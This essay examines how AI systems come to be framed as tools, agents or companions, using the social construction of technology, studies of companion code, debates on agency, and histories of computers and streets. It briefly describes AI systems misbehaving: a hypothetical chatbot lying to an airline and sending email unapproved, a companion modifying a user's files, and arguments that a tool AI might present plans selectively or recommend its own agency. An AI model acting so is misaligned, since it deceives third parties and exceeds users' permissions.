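# How the framing of AI systems as tools, agents or companions becomes settled

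## What does it mean for the framing of a technology to be settled?

A framing describes what kind of thing a system is. It carries expectations about how people will use the system and who is responsible when something goes wrong. Three framings of artificial intelligence (AI) are in common use. Under the tool framing, an AI system is an instrument through which its user or operator acts. Under the agent framing, the system itself pursues goals and takes actions. Under the companion framing, it is a social partner with whom a person has a relationship. People can describe the same software in all three ways.

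Suppose a man asks a chatbot to get him a refund for a flight he missed. He has talked to it most evenings for a year, and it has access to his email account. The chatbot falsely tells the airline that a doctor had forbidden him to fly, and sends the email before he has read it. People will judge this differently depending on how they frame the chatbot, even though the software is the same. Someone who holds the tool framing will say that the man used software to send a false statement, much as he might have typed one in a word processor. He is therefore responsible, unless the software was defective, in which case its maker may be. Someone who holds the agent framing will say that the chatbot made the false statement in pursuit of a goal the man had set. Because he wanted a refund but never chose the lie, they will focus on whoever built the system, gave it the power to send email and left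 it unsupervised. Someone who holds the companion framing will consider the year of evening conversations and ask what a company owes to a person who has come to confide in its product.

A large language model, the technology behind such chatbots, is a program that has learned to produce text by training on a very large body of it. Earlier chatbots followed fixed rules, according to a video script in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), while developers now use language models to build both productivity tools and social companions. An AI agent is a product in which a model plans and carries out actions through other programs. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers make one by giving the model access to a memory, a web browser or a computer interface; they call these additions, and the code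 that joins them to the model, "scaffolding". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an agent as also working "with little to no human oversight". A companion chatbot is one that a company designs or sells, or that a law defines, as a source of ongoing social or emotional relationship. California's *CA SB243*, a statute on such products, covers systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs.

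A product's name does not decide how people frame it. A firm can buy an AI agent and regard it as a tool. *The Role of Generative AI in Facilitating Social Interactions* (2025), a review of published designs, notes that people may take a chatbot framed as an agent and use it as a co-authoring tool. Conversely, the people in *Large Language Lovers* (2026) had companion relationships with general-purpose AI, and they disliked the word "user" because they felt it made their experiences seem less valid.

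*Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) gives evidence that the framing of AI is still unsettled. It draws on millions of newspaper articles and social media posts, and on interviews with 57 AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023. One of the three main debates it identifies is over what an AI system is, with answers ranging from a conventional software tool to a humanlike coworker or companion. AI professionals also used these descriptions to assign responsibility for AI's effects on society. The paper borrows the term "framing contest" from sociology for a period in which professionals, users and journalists each press for the description they favour. The interviews ended in 2023, so they provide little evidence about the AI agents that companies have sold since.

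### The social construction of technology

Pinch and Bijker (1984), in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, set out a sociological theory of how such contests end, now known as the social construction of technology. It explains what a technology becomes by negotiation among groups that see it differently. They adapted it from the study of scientific disputes, where some sociologists had adopted the rule that they should explain accepted and rejected beliefs by the same kinds of cause, and never explain a belief's success by its being true. Applied to technology, this means that a historian following the rule can't say a design won simply because it worked. Groups may have disagreed about what counted as working, and the historian has to explain how they came to agree.

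The theory has three main concepts. A relevant social group is a set of people who share one meaning of a technology. It may be an army, a company or unorganised individuals, and its members need not use the technology. Pinch and Bijker count among the relevant groups for the bicycle the "anti-cyclists", who threw stones at riders and pushed sticks into their wheels. The theory holds that a problem exists only where some group has it, so whether a bicycle is "too dangerous" depends on who hopes to ride it and for what. Interpretive flexibility means that different groups give the same technology different meanings. Closure is the end of the dispute between them, after which people take one meaning for granted.

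### What happened to the bicycle

The high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s and 1880s, known as the Ordinary or penny-farthing, had a very large front wheel and a small trailing one. Its typical riders were "young men of means and nerve" who rode for sport and wanted speed. The pedals turned the front wheel directly, so once a rider was pedalling as fast as he could, only a bigger wheel would make him faster. One turn of the pedals carried him about ten and a half feet on a 40-inch wheel and nearly fifteen on a 56-inch wheel, the size on the Rudge Ordinary of 1892. Builders who served these riders kept enlarging the wheel.

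Women and older men saw the same machine as a hazard. The rider sat almost over the centre of the front wheel and was likely to go over the handlebars if it struck a brick or a large stone. Women were also not supposed to ride at all. An 1885 advice column conceded that to ride a bicycle "is not in itself sinful", at least if there was no other way to get to church. Builders who took the danger seriously lowered the front wheel, moved the saddle back and made the fork less upright, as in the Xtraordinary of 1878 and Lawson's Bicyclette of 1879. *The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research*, a later summary of the theory in *A Companion to the Philosophy of Technology*, states that "There is not one artifact; there are many." These included the Macho machine and the Unsafe machine.

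This is a stronger claim than that people feel differently about a product. Pinch and Bijker concede that it is easy to show that the social meaning of television varies from one setting to another, and much harder to show that what counts as a working television set varies too. They think the bicycle is an example of the harder case, because its two meanings led to two lines of design, one with higher wheels and one with lower. Likewise, the companion framing of AI would matter more if it also led companies to build different chatbots than if it only changed how people talked about them.

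The dispute produced the "safety bicycle". Pinch and Bijker treat its invention as a nineteen-year process, from 1879 to 1898, rather than an event. At the start, the relevant groups saw a wide range of two- and three-wheeled machines. By the end, "safety bicycle" meant low wheels, a chain to the rear wheel, a diamond-shaped frame and air tyres, and a speaker no longer had to mention any of these. Pinch and Bijker call this gradual hardening of a meaning stabilisation, and they stress that it comes in degrees and can be further along in one group than in another.

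Pinch and Bijker describe two ways in which a dispute can close. In one, rhetorical closure, somebody declares the problem solved and the relevant groups come to agree, whether or not anyone has fixed it. An advertisement for the Facile, a bicycle with a 40- or 42-inch wheel, promised "almost absolute safety", although engineers of the day knew that its height and the rider's forward position were dangerous. The advertisement is evidence of an attempt at rhetorical closure, but Pinch and Bijker do not show that it persuaded anyone. They do show an outcome in their example from science. The physicist Robert Dicke claimed to have observed that the Sun is wider at its equator than from pole to pole, which threatened one of the main successes of Einstein's general relativity. Henry Hill then published a measurement that contradicted Dicke's, and from then on physicists cited Hill whenever the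 subject came up, without exploring possible loopholes in his experiment. Hill's result counted for more with the wider community than with the specialists closest to the dispute.

The other way to settle the framing of a technology is to redefine the problem it solves. The standard example is the air tyre, which Dunlop and its other supporters first offered as a cure for vibration. Most engineers thought it a monstrosity in theory and in practice. The general public found it ugly and laughed at the "sausage tyre". Sporting cyclists on high-wheelers did not regard vibration as a problem. Then somebody fitted air tyres to a racing bicycle. The crowd at the track laughed until the bicycle outpaced every rival, and soon no serious racer would compete on anything else. Sporting cyclists and the public had accepted the tyre as a way to go as fast as possible, although nobody had persuaded them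 that they needed a cure for vibration.

The air tyre really was faster on the track, and a good theory has to account for that. But people also had to treat racing as the proper test of a bicycle, and Pinch and Bijker point out that they didn't have to. Speed need not be a bicycle's most important quality, and a track is not much like a road. Both the tyre's speed and the choice of test therefore contributed to closure. In the case of AI, a company that answers worries about emotional dependence by announcing that its chatbot is only a tool is attempting rhetorical closure. If the worried people instead came to accept the chatbot's long memory of past conversations because it saved them time at work, that would be closure by redefinition, and their original worry would remain.

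### Technological frames

Bijker later added the concept of a technological frame to explain why a group goes on seeing a technology in one way. A frame consists of the goals, problems, theories, rules of thumb, testing procedures and examples through which a group understands a technology. According to Prell's *Rethinking the Social Construction of Technology through 'Following the Actors'* (2009), a frame develops between people as they interact and does not belong to any one person or institution. Some members are deeply involved in a frame and others only slightly, and a person can take part in more than one.

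A technological frame is broader than a framing. A framing is a description, such as "this is a tool", while a technological frame includes the measures, model products and other working methods that make the description seem obvious to the people who use them. Engineers who regard a chatbot as a tool might measure its errors per task and take the spreadsheet as their model of a good product. A team that regards it as a companion might measure how often people come back and how they feel afterwards. Each team would collect evidence that fit its own description and have little reason to collect the other's.

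### Objections to the theory

The theory is good at showing that a technology could have turned out otherwise, but weaker at explaining why the technology turned out as it did. *The Social Construction of Technology* (Klein and Kleinman, 2002) collects the main objections, some new and some from earlier critics.

A weakness of Pinch and Bijker's theory is that it treats social groups as equals. Their diagram puts the artefact in the middle with the groups around it, as if each had the same influence. Rosen (1993), in *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes*, makes a similar criticism of their account of the bicycle. Women and elderly men made up more than half of the adult population, yet Pinch and Bijker don't say how many of them cycled or which classes they came from. Their scheme also can't show that "women" and "young men of means" had very different power in Victorian society.

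A related objection concerns groups excluded from decisions. Bijker's method is to interview a few of the people involved, ask them who else matters, and continue until no new names come up. Klein and Kleinman answer that people excluded from a decision are the least likely to be named by those who made it. Their best example comes from Bijker's own history of the fluorescent lamp. Lamp manufacturers and electricity companies settled on a high-intensity lamp, which kept up sales of both bulbs and electricity. A high-efficiency design would have let households buy less electricity. Bijker mentions in passing that nobody informed the public, then continues describing how the two industries reached agreement.

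The objection most relevant to AI is that the theory describes consensus without explaining it. In Klein and Kleinman's reading, Bijker often reports that a group or a design succeeded but never says why. He mentions the persuasive force of speed in the bicycle case without saying what made that argument persuasive. He credits the Edison Company's strong position to its patents without asking why some firms can defend a patent and others cannot. Klein and Kleinman regard the technological frame as a step towards an answer, but think the idea of power Bijker attaches to it comes too late in his book and is too vague.

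Klein and Kleinman's remedy is to study the resources each group holds and the rules under which the groups meet. Resources include money, influence over policy, and what they call cultural resources, which are beliefs so widely shared that a group can appeal to them without argument. Labourers could not afford an early bicycle, for example, so what they might have wanted from it had no effect on the design, while magistrates and county officials who cycled could get the highway authorities to attend to bad roads. Rules decide who may take part and when discussion has to stop. They can also keep a dispute open, and Klein and Kleinman cite work on American weapons programmes in which so many bodies could demand changes that the designs were never settled. A group may also agree only because it depends on another, as when the lamp makers gave way to the electricity companies because they could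 not promote a new lamp without them.

Prell found much the same in a small modern case, the making of Connected Kids, a website about youth services in Troy, New York. She followed the project and interviewed 37 participants. It began with a city official who wanted local organisations to communicate better. Two university professors agreed to lead it, and with a colleague they obtained $900,000 from the US National Science Foundation. Prell started with the concept of technological frames but concluded that, because it included everything, it obscured the most important influence, access to resources. A single local project cannot establish a general rule, but she reached this conclusion by listening to the participants, which is the theory's own method.

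Klein and Kleinman offer concepts more than proof, and they admit that the structures they point to are products of earlier negotiation. Even so, their correction seems right. To study how AI is framed, one has to find out what power each group has, as well as who calls a chatbot a tool and who calls it a companion. A company can redesign the product overnight and a court can order damages, while individual customers are many and scattered, and often the most they can do is decline to buy.

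### Signs that a framing has closed

Closure is hard to see while it is happening, but the theory suggests four signs of it in the case of AI: rival descriptions fade from public use, companies design products around one of them, courts and lawmakers assume it, and new incidents no longer reopen the debate.

The earliest sign that a framing is settling is a change in how people describe the technology. Pinch and Bijker propose to measure stabilisation by how many definitions and explanations people attach when they mention a thing, and Prell notes that its names tend to get simpler. If journalists stopped writing that a chatbot "acts as a kind of" assistant or friend, and readers did not notice the omission, one meaning would have become accepted. This measure can mislead, because patents include explanations that people would omit in conversation, however settled the meaning is, and a description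 may disappear from newspapers because the people who hold it have no access to them.

Products are better evidence of a settled framing, since they cost money to change. By 1898, builders of safety bicycles no longer had to decide where to put the chain. For AI, the equivalent would be that companies stopped selling the same model as an office tool to one customer and a friend to another, and dropped the features that belonged to the losing description from new designs.

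In law, a sign that a framing is settled is that judges presume it. A judge who applies product rules to a chatbot without discussing whether it is a product is treating the question as closed, while one who spends ten pages on the question is treating it as open. Legislators are still defining what a companion chatbot is, and their definitions differ. As the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* observes, New York's law refers to a chatbot's ability to retain a user's history or start conversations unprompted, and California's does not, which makes California's definition slightly broader.

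An accident is the hardest test of whether a framing is settled. When a cyclist falls today, people ask about the brakes, the road and the driver behind, not whether a bicycle is really a means of transport. A framing of AI will be settled when people respond to a death or a large financial loss by arguing about who was careless, not about what kind of thing the system is.

These signs need not arrive together, and closure can be partial. Courts might presume that chatbots are products while millions of people go on treating them as friends. Racers and the public accepted the air tyre before engineers did. Closure can also be reversed, though Prell says this is rare. Bicycle design had been largely settled since the early twentieth century. Then, in the 1970s, a few riders in Marin County, California, began fitting old children's bicycles with motorcycle brake levers and racing them down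 a mountain. According to Rosen, the mountain bikes that followed reopened disputes over frame shape. Riders in the logging country of the American Northwest wanted steeper angles than the Californians did, and the designs did not converge until about 1989. The dispute was over a few degrees in the angles of the tubes, and most of the safety bicycle's design did not change.

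## Do technical facts decide whether an AI system is a tool, an agent or a companion?

Technical facts only partly decide whether an AI system is a tool, an agent or a companion, because a developer can build all three from the same model. The developer can say, without any negotiation, whether a system stores past conversations, whether it can send an email without approval, and what it does while its user is away. But publishing these facts would not end the dispute over how to frame the system.

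### One model, three products

A language model takes a piece of text and gives each possible next fragment, or token, a probability. A program picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The model stores nothing between runs. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) compares it to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs. A chat program therefore feeds the earlier conversation back to the model with each new message.

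A model with only this training will continue a question in any way that seems likely, which may not be an answer. Lazar (2024) explains in *Frontier AI Ethics* that developers make it useful by training it on examples of helpful responses, then having people compare pairs of its answers and adjusting it towards the kind they prefer. In the resulting question-and-answer service, the user types, reads the reply and decides what to do about it, so this version fits the tool framing most easily.

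To make an agent, a developer writes a program that scans the model's output for requests in a set form. If the output contains a request for a calculation, the program runs it and adds the result to the model's next input. The same method works with a web browser or an email account, which lets the model's output have effects outside the conversation. Barandiaran and Almendros list five kinds of addition that developers use to turn chatbots into "agents": longer memory, planning, checks by the model on its own output, access to tools, and several models working together. Planning usually runs as a loop in which the program prompts the model to split a goal into steps, carries out one, reports the result and prompts the model for the next. The developer or user also sets what the program may do without approval. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and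 Governance*, contrast a financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that can execute trades worth millions of dollars, though both could use the same model.

A companion can begin with only a few lines of instructions. In *Between Puppet and Actor*, Sun and Gualeni (2025) instructed GPT-4 to be a human girl named Lily, who had human flesh and must never mention being an AI. When they asked whether her home had a window, the model described a street, some old trees and a squirrel, none of which they had supplied. Developers can add stored notes about the user, so that the model can refer to last week's conversation as Lily, and a timer that runs the model when the user hasn't written, so that Lily can write first.

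These products overlap. In 2024, Lazar already counted companion apps such as Replika as rudimentary agents. The chatbot that lied to the airline in the earlier example would need nearly every part described here: access to email, permission to send the message before the man had read it, and memory of a year of evening conversations.

### What separates a companion from an assistant

Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026), in *A Life of Its Own*, looked for the difference in the code. From 93 eligible open-source projects they chose twelve: four companions, four assistants, three add-on components and one system, Letta Code, whose documentation offers it for both purposes. They examined each project on five dimensions:

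- memory, meaning what the system keeps about the user and who can change it;
- persona and identity;
- proactivity, meaning when the system may contact the user and what holds it back;
- background activity while the user is away;
- actions outside the conversation, and who authorises them.

The researchers read the code and prompts but did not run the programs, so their findings concern what developers set up and may not match how the systems behave in use.

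Companions and assistants share the same mechanisms, but developers used them for different purposes. Systems of both kinds store memories, run the model while the user is away and send messages that nobody requested. If the user doesn't open the app all afternoon, pulse, a companion, runs the model on a timer called a heartbeat and prompts it to select one of four options: exploring, creating something, contacting the user or resting. Even if the model selects resting, the program saves a short note about the interval and includes it in later heartbeats. The companion may then tell the user how it spent the afternoon. Sentient, an assistant, can use the same time to merge duplicate records about the user and resolve contradictions between them.

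Memory followed a similar pattern. GAIA, an assistant, is instructed to use the user's own statements as evidence about the user, but not the assistant's claims, so that a guess is not later treated as fact. Miru, a companion, stores the model's impressions of the user without the user's confirmation. The systems also had different reasons for contacting users. Sentient uses a model to judge whether a suggestion is worth sending, given its timing and the user's priorities, while Miru's prompt gives a long silence as a reason for a light greeting. Feng and colleagues point out that a user can dismiss an unwanted reminder as unhelpful, but that dismissing a "thinking of you" message may feel more like a rebuff.

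These tendencies had exceptions on both sides. N.E.K.O, a companion, records the user's corrections and keeps only conversations the user took part in. Sentient, an assistant, stores facts about the user's health and relationships. Leon, another assistant, keeps a first-person account of its own service habits.

The projects shared technical components, so the researchers could not have sorted them by components alone. They used the purpose stated in each project's documentation and default persona. A "companion" in this study is therefore a system whose developers present it as a friend, partner or character. As with the bicycle, different meanings went with different designs, since developers who described their products differently also configured the same components differently. The sample is small and hand-picked, and the researchers could not inspect the code of commercial companies,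 which may do otherwise.

In the second half of the study, Feng and colleagues examined whether knowing the technical facts changes how people see a system. They interviewed ten women who had built or modified their own AI companions, nine of whom described theirs as romantic partners. One had mentioned in passing a school she regretted not attending, and after a scheduled wake-up, her companion searched the school's website. She had set up the wake-up herself and knew how it worked, but said that "what he wanted to do was something he decided at that moment". The interviews show that a person can understand the mechanism in detail and still see the system as a companion. They don't show how common this view is, because the researchers recruited people who already had lasting relationships with their systems.

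### Is a language model an agent at all?

The historian Yuval Harari told *The Daily Show* that AI "is not a tool, it is an agent", because it can make decisions and invent ideas by itself. Margaryan (2025) quotes him in *AI is not an agent* and disagrees. She argues that an agent acts with forethought and intention, regulates its own conduct and reflects on itself, and that current machines can't do these things. She also rejects talk of "collaboration" between people and AI because, in her view, collaborators need a similar capacity for intentional action or moral responsibility.

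Harari judges a system by what it produces, while Margaryan judges it by the capacities behind that output. A program that writes out a plan before its first step shows "forethought" on one reading of the word but not on another. Margaryan also makes a claim about what ought to happen, which is that AI should remain under human control and serve human purposes. Someone could agree with that and still think that some AI systems act on their own, and might even insist on control for that reason.

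Barandiaran and Almendros give a more detailed argument against agency. They start from the idea that an agent does something by itself according to goals or norms. They then set three conditions for agency, which they illustrate with a bacterium that swims towards sugar.

The first condition for agency is individuality, which means that an agent produces or at least sustains itself, as a bacterium does when it builds its own membrane. A language model depends on people and machines to build it and keep it running. The second is normativity, which means that the agent's standards of good and bad come from its own needs. Sugar is good for the bacterium because it would die without food. A model's standards come from a measure of error that developers chose for its training, and it is in no danger if it answers badly. The third, interactional asymmetry, requires the agent to be the source of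 what it does. When a nurse turns a hospital patient over in bed, the patient benefits from the movement but does not perform it. Barandiaran and Almendros regard a language model as reactive because a prompt sets it going. They concede that tools and planning loops bring it closer to meeting this condition, but they think it still fails the other two. They conclude that it is a language automaton, "a library-that-talks".

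The facts in Barandiaran and Almendros's argument are mostly beyond dispute, though one is dated. They say that a model never notices its mistakes unless someone prompts it, yet they also report that developers now build self-checking into "reasoning" models. Their larger point still holds, because the standard used in the checking comes from training. The argument depends mainly on their definition of agency, which comes from a tradition that takes living things as its model. They acknowledge that a language model can easily count as an agent in a rival tradition, which defines the mind by its ability to draw inferences from representations of the world. The philosopher Luciano Floridi requires only that an agent be able to act without outside direction, and he describes such systems as agency without intelligence. Barandiaran and Almendros insist that social convention should not decide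 what these systems are. But two engineers could agree about every line of the code and still disagree about whether the system is an agent, because they had learned different theories of agency.

Another approach is to stop asking for a yes or no. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compare seven definitions from computer science. One of the oldest counts as an agent anything that people can view as sensing its environment and acting on it, which would seem to include a thermostat. From the common elements they derive four dimensions, each with levels from 0 to 5. Autonomy is how far a system acts without outside direction. Efficacy combines how much it can change its surroundings with how much those surroundings matter to people. Goal complexity covers whether it can break a goal into parts and balance them, and generality is the range of tasks it can handle. They apply the scale to four systems, all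 of them now old:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

These scores don't produce a single ranking. The car has the most autonomy but is less general than either chatbot. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel stress that one underlying model can have very different profiles depending on its tools and setting, so we can't say whether "the model" is an agent without knowing what it is connected to. Assigning the levels also takes judgement. For example, AlphaGo completely masters its game but gets the lowest efficacy score of the four because it can't affect anything outside the game.

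The scale sets no score above which people should call a system an agent, and it has no dimension for companionship. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel list digital companions such as Replika among the forms that AI agents may take, so a system can be both an agent and a companion. Other classifications go by the role that a technology plays, so the same software can change category when its use changes. *The Role of Generative AI in Facilitating Social Interactions* uses one by the researcher B. J. Fogg, under which a language model is a tool when it suggests topics for a meeting, a medium when it translates between two people, and an agent when it is the conversation partner.

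### The 1997 debate over software agents

Before language models existed, designers were arguing about whether software should act on a user's behalf, as the computer scientists Shneiderman and Maes did in *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (1997).

Ben Shneiderman, of the University of Maryland, argued that people will take responsibility for a result if they feel in control of it, which requires being able to predict what their actions will do. Software should therefore display the possibilities and let users choose. In this style, which he called "direct manipulation", users point at objects on a screen, see the effect within a tenth of a second and can reverse it. One of his displays plotted 4,700 young offenders by age and by how long officials had taken to decide on their treatment. Some unexpected lines that looked like a bug turned out to be groups of youths whom the authorities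 had brought in on the same day on the same drug charge. He doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate all the patterns that a person would see. He also objected to talk of "intelligent, autonomous agents" because he said it encouraged newspapers to hold the computer responsible for failures, when the cause was always a programmer or an operator.

Pattie Maes, of the MIT Media Laboratory, argued that people had a growing number of things to keep track of and should be able to delegate some of them to software. The World Wide Web changed constantly and had no overall order, so no display could show all of it, and its new users had little training. She thought software should therefore learn a person's interests, keep running while they did something else, and take the initiative. In her group's Kasbah system, a student could tell an agent to sell a second-hand CD for $12, accept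 no less than $9 and hold out for two months. She admitted that delegating means giving up some control, but said she didn't mind giving up the same kind of control to her car mechanic. She also limited her claim to tasks where mistakes do little harm, because she thought it would be very hard to build agents that were always right.

By the end of their debate, Maes and Shneiderman agreed on much of the design. Maes said that agents complement a well-designed display rather than replace it. Shneiderman accepted software that adapts out of sight, as long as what the user sees stays predictable. They still disagreed about the word "agent", even when discussing Firefly, a recommendation service whose workings they both knew. Shneiderman praised the service, which came from a company Maes had co-founded, but said he could find no agent in it. Its website never used the term, although the company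 had previously been called Agents, Inc. Maes replied that Firefly did have an agent, which monitored people's preferences and made suggestions.

### Would a tool stay a tool?

The next version of the argument was about far more capable systems. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed that developers build advanced AI as a tool. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the writer Gwern, quotes his case at length. His example was Google Maps, which calculates which route scores best and then displays it. An agent would do the same calculation and then carry out the best action. Karnofsky said that programmers can separate the calculation from what follows it in nearly all existing software, so even a very powerful program could simply display its result. He argued that such a program would have no goal that deceiving its user could serve,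 so it would be much safer than an agent and still extraordinarily useful.

Critics disputed the inference from Google Maps to a powerful AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose institute Karnofsky had been criticising, replied that Google Maps is far simpler than a human brain. The program that won a million-dollar prize for predicting film ratings blended 107 algorithms, and its predictions were already much harder to explain. A person checking a plan from a more complex system may miss its flaws, because the summary might leave out the drawback people would care about most or present the plan in the most attractive light. The short essay *Tools want to become agents* adds that the best plan for reaching a goal uses the available resources well, and that the AI is one of the most effective of those resources. A tool asked for the best plan may therefore recommend that it be turned into an agent.

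Gwern objects that people would not leave such a system as a tool even if they could. His economic argument uses Amdahl's law, which limits how much a process can speed up when only part of it improves. If a human supervisor takes up half the time needed for a trading decision, improving the program can at most double the speed. The better the program gets, the more its owner gains by removing the supervisor. People may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", where humans play with the help of programs, the humans at first chose most of the moves, but by around 2007 they were losing games through their own errors, including slips of the mouse. Gwern also says that people use a map because they want to reach their destination, so they would prefer a system that takes them there.

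He also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools as well as more useful. A system that can choose which data to study, how long to compute and which outside sources to consult should learn better than one that can't. An agent can also decline to act, so it can match any tool if it learns when acting doesn't help.

Language models only partly support this second argument. They acquired much of their ability by predicting a fixed body of text, without taking any actions. Developers later improved the models' reasoning, as Gwern would expect, with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out solutions and is rewarded for the better ones. Text prediction also blurs Karnofsky's distinction between calculating and acting. Gwern notes that GPT-3 learned to imitate agents from text alone, so a developer who trains a model as a tool may end up with one that can imitate an agent.

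The economic argument has held up better. By 2025, Anthropic had given Claude the ability to move a cursor and click, OpenAI had launched ChatGPT Agent, and Salesforce had set a goal of one billion agents by the end of the year. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, gives the same explanation as Gwern, that companies make AI more agentic because users want it and it makes business sense. Adding agency has also become easy. Six of the ten women Feng and colleagues interviewed in 2026 had never programmed before they built or modified their companions.

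Yet people have kept some control. One of those women lets her companion order takeaway food but confirms the order before it spends her money. Another cut hers back to read-only access after it modified files on her computer and disrupted its own messaging connection. The researchers were also selective. They had OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent, draft their records for three of the twelve projects, checked the drafts against the code, and wrote up the other nine without it. Gwern expected law and the fear of rare disasters to slow the change. These cases suggest that users set limits themselves, handing over some tasks, keeping approval of others, and taking permissions back after an accident. The same system can be closer to a tool when it spends money and closer to an agent when it writes a diary.

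### Which disagreements can facts settle?

Facts can settle what a system does without help. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest measuring this by how long a person would need for the tasks the system completes reliably. Inspecting the code can also show who or what makes the final decision about an action, which users often can't tell from conversation. Feng and colleagues found three ways of handling unrequested messages. Miru's code checks whether the user has recently been active before it delivers one. GAIA's prompt instructs the model to stay silent after a mistaken activation, but no code enforces this. In dylan-heartbeat, an add-on for companions, the program sends whatever the model writes to the user's phone unless the output contains a marker for "no action". An unwanted message from Miru means that the developer's check missed a case, one from GAIA means that the model disregarded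 its instructions, and one from dylan-heartbeat may not mean that anything went wrong.

In the missed-flight case, the same kind of inspection could show whether the email program was supposed to wait for approval, whether the man had switched that requirement off, and whether the model's instructions included sticking to the truth. Those answers matter under every framing. They can also prove a description false. For example, a company can't honestly say that its chatbot only answers questions if a timer makes it message users first.

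Technical facts don't determine whether an AI system that produces and sends a false sentence has told a lie, or whether a year of evening conversations creates a relationship in which the company has duties. The answers depend on which definition of agency or companionship people choose, and the available definitions come from biology, computer science, philosophy and the marketing of the products. Which definition prevails will depend partly on who gets to apply it and for what purpose.

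## How did earlier technologies get a settled meaning, and did it last?

Americans have disputed what computers, city streets, cars and social media are for. In each dispute, organised groups influenced the answer at least as much as technical facts did, and the answer affected whom people blamed for harm. Some answers lasted for decades, but several of the disputes later reopened, at least in part.

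### Computers: giant brains or obedient machines

In February 1946 the US Army showed reporters ENIAC, a 30-ton electronic calculator in Philadelphia. It calculated the path of a shell in 20 seconds, ten seconds less than the shell's flight would have taken. People employed to do these calculations, known as "computers", needed three days. Newspapers called the machine a brain, a robot and a wizard, and one Philadelphia headline said that it "Thinks Faster than Einstein".

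Martin (1995), in *ENIAC*, analysed the headlines of 43 newspaper articles and five journal articles from 1946 and 1947. Engineers tried from the start to correct the image of the computer as a brain. John Mauchly, one of ENIAC's inventors, told a school student that the machine could do arithmetic but not algebra, so a person had to decide beforehand which sums it should do. The British physicist D. R. Hartree complained to the London *Times* about the headline "An Electronic Brain". The paper printed his letter under a heading that called the term misleading, but British journalists kept using the term.

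Surveys between 1963 and 1991 found that a significant number of people still regarded computers as "awesome thinking machines". Martin attributes this largely to the early press coverage. But the first of these surveys came 17 years after ENIAC's unveiling, so people could have got the idea elsewhere.

Calling computers "brains" became a commercial problem once companies began selling them to offices in the early 1950s. *Collier's* magazine ran an article titled "Can a Mechanical Brain Replace You?", and Time's *The Brain Builders* reported alarm among labour unions. IBM, which would soon dominate the industry, set out to reassure people. *The Cosa Nostra of the Data Processing Industry* (Ensmenger, 2010) describes how IBM helped to sponsor *Desk Set*, a 1957 romantic comedy about librarians who fear that a computer will take their jobs, and supplied its equipment and operators. In the film,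 the computer malfunctions when a technician asks about "Curfew" instead of Corfu, and a bobby pin fixes it. Ensmenger says the film's message was that computers were "useful but dimwitted servants". Penn State's *Attack of the Giant Brains*, which draws on Charles Yood's research in IBM's archives, adds that the industry's campaign included testimony before Congress.

IBM's sales staff also used the slogan "computers can only do what we program them to do," according to the trade publication IT Jungle (2014). It says IBM adopted the line, and announced that it would suspend research on artificial intelligence, after frightened customers stopped ordering. The story is hard to check because IT Jungle published it more than fifty years later and, according to a history from Taiwan's National Chengchi University (NCCU), the many books that mention the episode are cryptic about it. Whoever first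 used the slogan, the idea had reached the business press by the time Burck (1964) explained in the *Fortune* article *Will the Computer Outwit Man* that people had to tell a computer how to do a task as well as what to do.

If a computer only follows instructions, its failures result from people's mistakes. When companies became disappointed with their computers in the late 1960s, the critics Ensmenger quotes blamed people. They said that salespeople and data-processing staff had promised too much, that managers had judged computers by "naive standards", and that software projects were late, over budget and full of bugs.

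Employment figures also helped the industry's case. A 1961 government study of 20 companies found that they had laid off only nine of the 2,800 employees affected by a large new computer. Yood considers the number a little misleading, because some companies moved workers to other departments and relied on marriage and pregnancy to reduce their female staff.

No single event settled the dispute. The tool framing became more firmly established in the industry than among the public, and even specialists went on arguing about it. Creative Computing (1977) listed the idea that a computer "can do only what it is told" as a myth, and described it as damaging because it limited what people could imagine doing with computers.

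The Soviet Union reached a similar framing in a different way. *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* describes how anti-American campaigns in the early 1950s attacked cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, as a bourgeois pseudoscience. Marxist-Leninist philosophers rejected the comparison between people and machines, and Soviet scientists came to see computers solely as "tools to think with". The Soviet Academy of Sciences did not recognise the term "AI" until 1987, when the US government was already several years into a $1 billion programme to build "machines that think". The Soviet state and military also valued computers, so a lack of interest in the hardware can't explain the difference.

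### Streets: how the pedestrian became a "jaywalker"

*Street Rivals* (Norton, 2007) applies Pinch and Bijker's theory to the American city street. Norton argues that in 1910 most people, including many motorists, would have agreed that streets were not for fast driving. A street was a public space for anyone, including children at play, who did not endanger or obstruct others. But the selling point of a car was that it could go faster than a horse. Traffic accidents probably killed more than 210,000 Americans in the 1920s, and about three-quarters of those who died in cities were pedestrians.

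At first, most people wanted to restrict the car. Judges and juries tended to side with pedestrians. In one survey, two-thirds of police chiefs wanted cities to require governors, devices that limit a car's speed. In Cincinnati in 1923, 42,000 people, more than a tenth of the population, signed petitions for a local law requiring governors that would shut off the engine at 25 miles an hour. Local car interests paid for a large campaign against it, and voters rejected the proposal by a wide margin.

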